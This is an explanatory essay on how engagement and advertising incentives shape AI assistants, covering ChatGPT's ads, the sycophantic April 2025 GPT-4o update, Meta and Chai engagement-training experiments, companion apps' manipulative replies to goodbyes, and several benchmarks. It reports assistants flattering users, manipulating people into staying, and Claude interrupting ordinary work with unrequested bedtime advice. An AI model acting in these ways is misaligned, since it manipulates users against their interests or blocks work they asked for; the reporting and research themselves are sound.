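Go combines a flat price with advertising. Heavier use lowers the company's profit under a flat price alone, but advertising can reverse this. On the invented figures, the company would make $2 a month from the teacher on an $8 plan without ads if he sent 20 messages a day, and lose $10 if he sent 60. With ads, it would make $14 at 20 messages a day and $26 at 60.

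Real ad revenue varies from message to message rather than holding steady at two cents. OpenAI reported in August that most campaigns used cost-per-click bidding, where the advertiser pays when someone clicks, or bidding aimed at outcomes such as sales. Many messages carry no ad. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, the marketing software company SE Ranking checked 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on about 26% of them. These prompts had an obvious link to shopping, so the share among all messages is presumably lower.

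This makes some conversations far more valuable than others. If the manager asks ChatGPT to compare accounting software, she might click on an ad worth several dollars, while her request to rewrite an apology probably earns nothing. The teacher's late-night conversations may also earn nothing, because OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations it treats as sensitive, and its *Ad policies* list loneliness, grief and relationship distress under "personal vulnerability". Those conversations might still earn money indirectly, since someone who confides in an assistant at night is likely to ask it shopping questions too.

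#### Revenue so far

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that ads were available in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In early December, the company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, put annualized advertising revenue at $3 billion. This figure scales up a recent period to a full year, and it followed Cyber Monday, a large online shopping day. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that the rate was $2 billion before the holiday season.

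$3 billion a year is $2.50 for each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users. That average includes subscribers who see no ads and people in countries without them, but it is still a small fraction of the $96 a year that a Go subscriber pays at the American launch price. People sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At that volume, $3 billion a year is about a third of a cent per message, which is less than in the example.

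Nobody outside OpenAI knows what an average message costs to answer. If it costs more than ads bring in per message, advertising has so far only reduced the loss on free messages. OpenAI's stronger financial reason to encourage free use would then still be the hope of selling subscriptions.

#### Changes to the rules

OpenAI has loosened several of its advertising rules since it began testing ads in ChatGPT. Its launch announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April the company stopped blocking ads by default near medical, legal and financial advice, though it still excludes conversations about a user's own health. Search Engine Journal counted four changes to the rules in five months, and noted in August that the launch announcement still had the old wording.

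OpenAI also changed how it ranks ads. At launch, it said that if several advertisers matched a conversation, it would show the most relevant ad first. By October, its help page, *Ads in ChatGPT*, listed both relevance and advertisers' bids as factors. The company began testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, which it announced in *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

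None of these changes clearly breaks any of the five principles, and the help page repeats the promise about time spent. But the changes give OpenAI more places to sell ads and more reason to favour advertisers who pay well.

### Zoë Hitzig's criticism

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI for two years, resigned on the day the test began. She had worked on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. In an essay for the New York Times, she objected to what advertising would do to the company over time. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she did not consider ads bad in themselves, since models are expensive to run and ads bring in money.

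Hitzig expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles. But in her essay, which DT Next reprinted, she argued that the company was building a business with "strong incentives to override its own rules". She cited Facebook, which promised early on that users would control their data and vote on policy changes. It later dropped the votes, and the Federal Trade Commission, an American consumer protection agency, found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public. Hitzig blamed gradual pressure from an advertising model that rewarded engagement. She thought the same process might already have started at OpenAI, which was reportedly trying to increase use.

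Hitzig also argued that ChatGPT's advertising could do more harm than Facebook's because of what people tell the chatbot. The Decoder quotes her describing users' conversations as "an archive of human candor that has no precedent", which people created partly because they believed they were talking to something with no hidden agenda. If the teacher has told ChatGPT that he is lonely, the system could use that to predict when he is likely to buy, and an advertiser could benefit without ever seeing the conversation.

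Events since then fit the first part of her prediction. The rules have loosened step by step, and each step looks reasonable by itself. For instance, a blanket ban on ads near medical advice would also block an ad for reading glasses. But there is no public evidence that ads have influenced ChatGPT's answers, or that OpenAI has started to optimize for time spent. Her forecast was about later versions of the ads, and ten months is a short time to test it.

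OpenAI does face the financial pressure she described. In April it said it expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026, according to The Daily Upside. If ad revenue grew steadily between the rates the company has announced, the year's total will be at most about half that. Such a shortfall would give OpenAI a reason to reconsider which conversations are closed to advertisers.

CIPPIC, a Canadian legal clinic that works on internet policy, criticised OpenAI's principles for describing what the company does now without committing it to anything in the future. That criticism is too sweeping, because OpenAI says it will "always" offer a way to avoid ads and will "never" sell users' data to advertisers. It does apply to the promise about time spent, which is in the present tense and includes neither "always" nor "never".

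### The case that advertising pays for free access

OpenAI defends advertising as a way to fund its free and Go plans. It says that keeping these plans fast and reliable takes a great deal of computing, and that ads let it offer their users more messages and better features. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, made the case more bluntly in February, after Anthropic's Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots. AIChief reports that he called Anthropic "dishonest" and said its product was expensive and mainly served "rich people". He also said that more people in Texas used ChatGPT for free than used Claude in the whole United States.

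The argument is sound but limited. On the invented figures, a free user who sends 20 messages a day costs $6 a month without ads and brings in $6 with them. A company without ads has to restrict that person or persuade them to pay, while a company with ads can let them carry on. For someone who can't afford $20 a month, this could decide whether they get help with a job application.

ChatGPT had a free plan for more than three years before it had ads, so free access did not strictly require advertising. Without ads, OpenAI could presumably have kept a smaller free plan and paid for it with subscriptions and investors' money.

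OpenAI lets free ChatGPT users turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day and lose some tools, such as image generation. When they reach the lower limit, ChatGPT may show a banner inviting them to upgrade or turn ads back on.

The extra messages that ads pay for benefit the job applicant. The lower limit might be more useful to the teacher, because it would interrupt him before one in the morning. But the banner would offer him two ways to continue and wouldn't suggest going to bed.

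### Anthropic's statement against advertising

Anthropic took the opposite position on 4 February 2026, five days before OpenAI's test began. In *Claude is a space to think*, it pledged to keep Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations and product placements in answers. The pledge was still on its website in mid-October.

The first of the statement's two reasons concerns the content of answers. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant without ads can explore stress, habits or the user's bedroom, while one that depends on ads also has to consider whether it could sell the user something. The user may not be able to tell which consideration produced the answer. OpenAI's principles address this by keeping the ad system separate from the model that writes the answers.

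Anthropic's second reason applies even if that separation is perfect. Ads beside the conversation still give a company an incentive to get people to spend more time and return more often, whereas, in Anthropic's words, "The most useful AI interaction might be a short one". OpenAI's promise about time spent partly addresses this, but the incentive remains as long as more conversations mean more ads. Anthropic also predicted that advertising would expand once a company had built it into its revenue targets, and OpenAI's first ten months of ads are consistent with that.

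The statement's claim that Claude's "only incentive is to give a helpful answer" is too strong. Avoiding ads removes one incentive to increase use, but Anthropic has two others because it earns its money from subscriptions and business customers. Like any subscription company, it has reason to worry when a light user like the manager starts using Claude less. It also sells metered access to operators, so it earns more when their users send more messages.

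Anthropic also qualifies its pledge. It says that ads users choose to see might avoid some of its concerns, and that it will be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the decision. It acknowledges that the choice has tradeoffs and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. As a competitor of OpenAI, it also had a commercial interest in drawing the contrast.

### Google and Meta

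Google and Meta already had large advertising businesses when they began to offer assistants. PPC Land (2026) reported in January that Google and Microsoft were earning billions from ad placements that use AI. Google shows ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. SE Ranking found ads there far less often than in ChatGPT, but it used a different set of queries, so the comparison is loose. Axios (2026) cites a forecast by the advertising company WPP Media that ads in generative AI products will bring in $100 billion a year worldwide by 2030, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google.

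A company that sells ads on its other products can make money from a message even if no ad appears beside it. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would, in most countries, use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and ads they see on its other services. If the teacher tells Meta AI about a hiking trip he is planning, he may see ads for boots on Instagram the next day. Each additional message then earns money by improving Meta's guesses about what he will buy. If the assistant asks him a friendly question about the trip, his answer gives Meta more information to use.

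## How the pursuit of use changes what an assistant says

A company that profits from heavy use doesn't need to tell its assistant to keep people talking. Suppose the company behind the teacher's assistant sells advertising, and its managers want more people to use the product each day. That goal can change what the assistant writes to him at eleven at night through a series of ordinary decisions:

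1. The managers need a number to check every week, so they choose the share of users who return the next day.
2. Engineers build several new versions of the model to improve its maths, its coding or its memory of past conversations. The versions also differ in ways nobody planned, and one happens to end more of its replies with a question.
3. The company runs an A/B test, and the version that asks more questions gets slightly more return visits.
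4. The company releases that version and starts the next round from it.

Suppose 20% of replies initially end with a question or an offer. In each round, the company tests a version with the current share against one with a share ten percentage points lower and one with a share ten points higher. If the version with the highest share wins every time, 80% of replies end that way after six rounds. Real tests are much noisier, and versions differ in many other respects, so the drift would be slower and might stop. But the share can rise without anyone deciding that the teacher should stay up, or even noticing the questions.

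Training on users' reactions can have the same effect faster. Developers use an A/B test to choose among a few finished versions, whereas a reward signal reinforces some replies over others thousands of times during training. If the reward rises whenever the user writes back, the model will learn to write whatever keeps users replying.

### ChatGPT's update of April 2025

OpenAI took most of these steps with an update that made ChatGPT so agreeable that the company withdrew it within days. For their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told them this was controversial because some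 colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure.

That month, engineers built many candidate updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

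OpenAI also has people try new models by hand. The Model Behavior team, which looked after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. It later explained that it went ahead despite its testers' impressions because the users who tried the model had responded well.

Users objected almost immediately. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version.

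The previous version, GG, dated from late March and had a similar problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, and GG was one of them. The company undid the latest round of changes but kept GG because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though nobody can say how many of these a less agreeable model would have prevented.

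#### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A longer account on 2 May described several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

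OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call" and promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block future releases, even when A/B tests looked good.

The two accounts don't quite match. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, while three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. OpenAI also wrote that users in the A/B test liked the new version, but it did not say that they came back more often. If the employees are right, OpenAI released HH partly because of a measure of use. Neither account suggests that anyone wanted a flattering assistant, and OpenAI's rules for its models discouraged flattery.

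Training can produce flattery even when users value accuracy more. Prolific, which recruits people for research, has collected more than 50,000 votes between pairs of models. It found that people rewarded substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that training on the pooled votes would still make a model sycophantic. To see how this could happen, suppose one more useful point adds 1 to a reply's score and a compliment adds only 0.4. Under the usual formula for turning a gap in scores into a probability, a reply with a compliment should still beat an equally useful reply without one about 60% of the time. Compliments are also easier for a model to add than useful points, and it can add them to every reply.

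Ratings also come too soon to capture slower effects. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google, 2026) calls this narrow focus on immediate preferences "alignment myopia", but stresses that training is only one cause of long-term harm. That seems right, since the manager would lose practice with any assistant that wrote good emails on request, however it was trained.

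### Return visits and the "Code Orange" memo

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it judges ChatGPT less by time spent or clicks than by "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It said it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

Return visits are a better measure than time spent. The drawn-out version of the manager's email assistant would do badly on return visits, since she stopped using it for most of her emails. But HH had also done well on them, if the Times's sources are right. In its statement, OpenAI therefore rejected a measure that had little to do with the April failure and kept the one that had contributed to it. A better test than either would be whether people did what they came for. The company said it was improving how it measured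 long-term usefulness but didn't explain how.

OpenAI released a new default model, GPT-5, the same month. It validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts considered it safer. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people with access to the company's Slack, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

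Growth of 5% is hard to reach through small product changes. ByteDance's personalized opening questions raised active days by 0.184%, and a company would need about 27 improvements of that size to reach the target. New users can supply some of the growth, but a team with a deadline will also look for anything that brings existing users back more often.

Faster answers, better code or a warmer personality could all meet a target like this. In mid-October Altman said that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and OpenAI gave users a choice of personalities, including "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". Users who pick "friendly" have at least chosen it, unlike those who received HH by default. No public evidence connects any particular change in ChatGPT's replies to the memo. OpenAI's spokesperson described the company's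 aim as "healthy engagement".

### Training on hearts and on continued conversations

Two companies have published experiments that show more directly how a measure based on users' behaviour changes an assistant's replies. They used different measures and got nearly opposite results.

#### Meta's heart reactions

Users of Meta's assistant, Meta AI, can press on a reply and mark it with a heart, called a Love Reaction. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, wanted to train the assistant on its users' reactions instead of relying only on hired annotators. They looked for a reaction that was common enough to collect, easy to interpret and associated with retention.

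Hearts had the strongest association with continued use. People who marked a ten-percentage-point larger share of replies with a heart on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The figure for thumbs-up clicks was 5%. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot presumably give more hearts and come back more.

The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. When they checked it on ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that Meta had seen in A/B tests. They then trained three versions of the assistant with the same weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights on hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

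| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more per 100,000 replies. The helpfulness score came from a separate reward model, not from users, so the people in the test may not have noticed the decline. Replies stayed about the same length but became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

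Meta had not intended the rise in "bye". People often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned the association and began to close conversations for no reason. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes answered gibberish by saying goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

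Meta had chosen hearts partly because they predicted retention, and the resulting assistant tried to end conversations. Han and colleagues report no retention figures from the A/B test, so it is unknown whether people came back more often.

#### Chai's longer conversations

Chai, a companion app where people talk to characters who act as friends, mentors or fictional figures, had tried a more direct approach two years earlier. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled each reply by what the user did next. The simplest version counted a reply as engaging if the user sent another message and as a failure if the conversation ended. A second counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. A third required a reply to pass both tests.

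The chatbot, which the team did not retrain, wrote four possible replies to each message, and a reward model trained on these labels picked the one it scored highest. Chai tested each reward model on a separate group of new users for thirty days and compared the results with those of a group whose chatbot had no reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Retention at 30 days |
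|---|---|---|
| send another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

At Chai, avoiding replies that people rejected barely lengthened conversations, but it raised retention about twice as much as aiming for longer conversations did. That difference is probably real, since the retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 percentage points. As at Bing, people came back more to a product that gave them what they wanted than to one that kept them busy, but Chai's retention rose most when it pursued both aims at once.

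The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the paper is a rough draft with "X%" in place of some results. Irvine and colleagues also assumed that people who kept talking were enjoying themselves. Chai asked users to rate about 5% of replies, but a rating of one reply doesn't show whether the user was glad to have talked for longer.

#### One goodbye, two measures

Suppose the teacher writes that he is going to bed. Under Chai's simplest labels, "Good night, sleep well" counts as a failure if he then goes to bed without replying. Asking what he is teaching tomorrow counts as a success if he answers. Under Meta's labels, the best reply is an affectionate goodbye, because people mark that kind of message with a heart.

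Meta's version would get him to bed sooner, but only by accident. The same tendency would cut him off in the middle of planning a lesson if his last message was unclear. Neither measure includes any information about his sleep. The labels were enough to produce both behaviors, so neither company had to write a rule about how to end a conversation.

### Replies to people who say goodbye

Some companion apps respond to a goodbye by trying to stop the person from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) begins by measuring how often people say goodbye to a chatbot. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% included a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. An app therefore often has a clear signal that a person wants to stop.

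They then tested six popular apps, with 200 conversations on each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two researchers sorted the replies into six kinds of manipulation. In the most common kind, the companion complained that the user was leaving too soon. In the others, it pleaded not to be abandoned, pressed the user with questions, hinted at something the user would miss, described holding the user back or ignored the goodbye.

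| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The rate for the first five apps together was 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and unlike the others it sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their view that a company's aims shape its app's behaviour. But a single app is weak evidence, and Chai had the lowest rate of the other five even though it had published research on training for longer conversations. Many of these apps' characters are also fictional, and a possessive character might resist a goodbye because its creator wanted drama.

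#### What the tactics do to people

De Freitas and colleagues also tested the effects of these replies by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative messages, chosen at random. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. All five manipulative messages kept them longer. The most effective was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People stayed for 98 seconds after reading it and sent 3.6 more messages. In a second experiment, it worked just as well after a five-minute conversation as after a fifteen-minute one, so it doesn't depend on a long relationship.

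Curiosity explained the extra use after the hint about one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages in all five groups. Enjoyment did not explain the extra use. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In about three quarters of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many were just being polite. A usage count would record these repeated goodbyes as further engagement.

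A minute and a half is a small loss, and a single message like this would not keep the teacher up until 1 a.m. But he might see one every night, and the hint can work again each time he tries to leave.

Only some of these tactics seem to make customers want to leave. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a single exchange with an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion begged them to stay and 74 after it described grabbing them by the arm. It was 43 after the hint about one more thing, about the same as after the neutral goodbye, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative.

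If a company tests several ways of answering a goodbye and measures retention, it will probably drop the needy and threatening ones, since people resent them. It could easily keep the hint, which held people longest and did the imaginary app no harm. But reading one exchange is very different from using an app for months, and over time people might tire of the trick or stop noticing it.

### Tests that score retention tactics

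These experiments used companion apps or a chatbot that imitated one. Several groups have tried to measure similar behaviour in the general-purpose models behind ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts written to provoke six kinds of manipulation, including "user retention". Each model answered each prompt once, and three of the models also judged the replies. The judges found retention tactics in an average of 77% of replies to the user-retention prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

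The label "user retention" is misleading because Kran and colleagues defined it as trying to foster a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. An assistant could pass their test while ending every reply with a teasing question, though it would fail if it told the teacher it would always be his friend. The prompts also invited bad behaviour, so the 77% figure does not estimate how often it occurs in ordinary use. Companies have since replaced all 14 models.

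Built In describes HumaneBench, from the organization Building Humane Technology, as a test of whether models protect well-being and respect users' attention, even when instructed to disregard those aims. ForkLog reported in late 2025 that 10 of the 15 models tested switched from helpful to harmful behaviour when told to ignore humane principles. GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did not. Operators can write such instructions, but even without them, models encouraged people to keep chatting after hours of conversation.

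#### The newest results

The most recent test covers ten models from 2026. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) converted 26 existing and new benchmarks, including HumaneBench, into 809 specific behaviours. For each behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 played a user in conversations of up to six turns with every model, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour occurred.

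On the HumaneBench criteria, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 64.4% of conversations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 34.0%. These figures are not comparable with the original HumaneBench scores, because the conversations were new. A criterion from another benchmark, on emotional dependence, required the models not to invite the user to continue or come back. They met it in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%), which covered three scenarios, two age groups and ten models.

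A result that low could mean that almost every current model tries to hold on to its users, or that the criterion is too broad. The simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the first attempt didn't work, and a single lapse anywhere in a conversation counted as a failure. If the judge counted a routine "let me know if you need anything else" as a lapse, nearly any polite assistant would fail. The models differed widely on other social behaviours, so their near-uniform failure here makes an overly broad criterion more likely.

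Experts find such judgments difficult too. Four or five specialists independently reviewed the same conversations for four of the HumaneBench criteria, and any two agreed between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the criterion. Across the whole benchmark, the experts' majority view did match the automated judge's in most of the conversations they reviewed. But Archiwaranguprok and colleagues themselves list "When does an attempt to sustain engagement become manipulative?" as an unresolved question.

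### When a follow-up offer is useful

The difficulty is greatest with general assistants, which rarely beg users to stay but often end a reply with an offer to do more. Many of these offers help. Suppose the supplier's email contains a question about an invoice and, near the end, a new delivery date. The manager asks the assistant for a reply about the invoice. If the assistant drafts it and then offers to confirm the date too, it points out something she may have missed, and she loses nothing by ignoring the offer.

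Suppose the assistant writes the draft, says that one phrase might annoy the supplier, and asks whether she wants to know which. She will almost certainly say yes, but the assistant could have named the phrase in the same sentence or fixed it. Like the hint about one more thing, this offer creates curiosity by holding back something that belonged in the answer. An offer to write three more versions of an already good email falls somewhere in between. It hides nothing, and some people like to choose, but for most it adds reading without improving the result.

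Timing also matters. The teacher's assistant might reasonably ask at eight in the evening whether he wants a quiz to go with his lesson plan. If he has just said good night, asking goes against his expressed wish to end the conversation. Even then, the assistant can have good reason to continue, for instance if he asked earlier for a reminder to send a form before midnight.

What a person has said they want can change which offer is better for them. Most people in the manager's job would welcome an offer to draft the next email too, but she wants to write without help. An offer to comment on her own attempt would serve her better, even though it would take more messages and more of her time that day. A rule that penalised anything that lengthens a conversation would exclude that offer.

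It would also rule out some ordinary kindness. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, a person told Meta AI that their day was going badly. The original reply ended by asking what was on their mind, while the reply with the higher predicted chance of getting a heart listed resources instead. Someone who has just said they are unhappy may well want to be asked what is wrong.

The share of people who accept an offer doesn't show whether the offer is useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, an offer can give the user more to gain or merely appeal to impulse, and the company sees another message either way. A company could learn more by leaving offers out of some replies at random. For example, if people who aren't offered a quiz often come back within the hour to ask for one, the offer saves users a step. If they rarely ask, the offer probably creates most of the demand for quizzes.

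That comparison would miss cases like the manager's, because she would never come back to ask about a delivery date she hadn't noticed. The company would also have to ask people some days later whether they were glad of the extra help. That is slower and more expensive than counting replies, and a two-week A/B test leaves little time for it.

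## Whether an assistant would advise its user to use it less

An assistant could stop making teasing offers and still never tell the manager that she no longer needs its help. Advice to use an assistant less can range from finishing an answer without adding anything to telling the user to cancel. The table lists the main kinds, roughly from least to most costly for the company.

| Advice | Example | What the company could lose |
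|---|---|---|
| End when the task is done | The assistant gives the manager her draft and adds nothing. | A message or two |
| Take a break | It tells the teacher at eleven that the rest can wait until tomorrow. | The rest of the session |
| Do the task unaided | It suggests that the manager answer the supplier herself. | That task, and similar ones once she has learned |
| Turn to someone else | It suggests that the teacher talk to his sister about their quarrel. | A whole subject of conversation |
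| Switch to a cheaper plan or a rival | It tells the manager that the free plan covers what she does. | Part or all of her subscription |
| Stop for good | It tells the teacher he would be better off without it. | The customer |

The order can change with how the company charges. If it charges a flat fee, it saves money when a heavy user like the teacher takes a break, as the pricing example showed, and it gains if its costliest subscribers leave. But most paying customers bring in more than they cost, so the company loses money when one of them leaves, however it charges.

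The source of the advice also matters. If the model tells the teacher to go to bed, it is responding to what he wrote, and its training or instructions made that reply more likely than another question. A pop-up follows a rule the company set, such as a time limit, and appears whether he is confiding in the assistant or finishing a lesson plan. If he sets his own reminder for eleven, or checks a usage dashboard like Claude's, the company has only supplied a tool. Pop-ups and timers are weak evidence of what the model would advise, because a company could offer good reminders alongside a model that never suggests stopping.

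### The sceptical argument

A sceptic would expect an assistant to give hardly any of this advice. The argument runs:

1. The company earns more when people use its assistant more.
2. The company controls what the assistant says.
3. The company will not train the assistant to lower the company's earnings.
4. Therefore, the assistant will not advise its users to use it less.

The first premise holds for advertising and metered billing but often fails for flat fees. OpenAI has also argued that its interests match its users', because people whom ChatGPT really helps will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". That argument is a good reason to give short answers that solve the problem. It doesn't help the manager much, since she may not need a subscription once she can write her own emails. Even if a flat fee makes a user's break profitable for the company, it doesn't make recommending a rival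 profitable.

The second premise is too strong. OpenAI did not set out to make ChatGPT flatter users, and Meta did not ask its assistant to say "bye" to people who weren't leaving. Companies have more control over which behaviours last than over which ones appear, because they can remove those they notice. But they may be less likely to notice an unintended behaviour that keeps people talking, since it can look like a successful update, than one that drives people away and shows up as a drop in usage that somebody investigates.

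Reputation and liability count against the third premise. *A new AI benchmark tests whether chatbots protect human wellbeing* notes that OpenAI faces several lawsuits over users who died by suicide or suffered life-threatening delusions after prolonged conversations. One such case could cost far more than many late-night messages bring in, and some laws now require reminders regardless of what the company prefers. But these pressures apply mainly to harm that outsiders can see, and nobody is likely to sue because an assistant didn't mention that the free plan would be enough.

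So the conclusion doesn't follow, but a weaker one might. Assistants could advise users to use them less when the developer would lose little revenue or when staying silent is risky, and seldom otherwise. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) gives a reason to take this version seriously. It draws on the law on fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put someone else's interests before their own. A developer that profits from engagement also controls the assistant's training, persona and memory, and when the assistant intervenes. The paper counts this combination as a conflict of interest even if no user is harmed. On this view, a company that corrects one bad behaviour has improved the assistant but still has the same conflict when it makes its next decision.

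A conflict of interest doesn't guarantee bad advice. Doctors who charge by the visit have one too, yet most still tell healthy patients that they needn't come back. Professional rules and the risk of losing a licence help keep them honest. The paper proposes similar safeguards for AI developers. Independent reviewers would check whether training serves users' interests, and developers would have to justify in writing any choice that put engagement first.

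### ChatGPT's break prompt

OpenAI announced a break reminder for ChatGPT on 4 August 2025. The reminder is a small white box headed "Just checking in", with the message "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" above two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful".

The message is phrased as a question and leaves the judgment to the user, which suits a company that can't tell whether a long session is a problem. But it includes no reason to stop and doesn't show how long the session has lasted. The buttons are odder, because one is for carrying on, the other is for thanking the company for asking, and neither is labelled "Take a break" or "Remind me in half an hour". Someone who wants to stop has to work out that they should close the app. For the teacher, a more useful message would be "It's 11:15, and you have to get up at six", with a button to save the conversation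 for tomorrow.

OpenAI said that it would keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear so that they "feel natural and helpful". The measure it uses could make a large difference. If designers keep whichever version gets the most clicks on "This was helpful", they will probably end up with a reminder that people find pleasant and ignore. A better measure would be whether people who stopped were glad of it the next day. The announcement gave no figures on how many people took a break. Without such data, 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* was sceptical that the prompts would work, and said they gave OpenAI "some cover from criticism".

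The break reminders cost OpenAI little when it introduced them, because ChatGPT did not yet carry ads. Now that a break can cost advertising revenue, any later change to the reminders would be better evidence of how OpenAI weighs users' interests against revenue than their introduction was.

The same announcement also shows why time in the product is a poor guide to reliance. It says ChatGPT's agent, which carries out tasks by itself, can help people "without being in the app at all", for instance by summarizing an inbox. If an agent answered the manager's suppliers while she was in meetings, she would spend almost no time in ChatGPT and get even less practice at writing.

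### Claude's advice to go to sleep

In spring 2026, many users reported that Claude was telling them to go to bed, unprompted, in the middle of ordinary conversations. PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) traced the behavior back to at least March and found it in models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session*, quotes users who called Claude's reminders to sleep "thoughtful" and others who found them annoying. Claude told one person to go to sleep again "For the THIRD time tonight". It often got the time wrong, and one user said it suggested resting at about 8:30 in the morning and continuing the next day. Another user complained to fellow users about "unsolicited bedtime enforcement" from a work tool after Claude tried to end their late-night coding.

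People offered several explanations:

- Anthropic had added the behaviour on purpose, to protect users' well-being.
- Anthropic wanted to save computing power by shortening conversations.
- Claude was repeating a phrase common in its training text. Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, suggested this, noting how much has been written about people's need for sleep.
- Hidden instructions in the system prompt were influencing it, or it was winding up conversations that had nearly filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI research lab, raised both possibilities.

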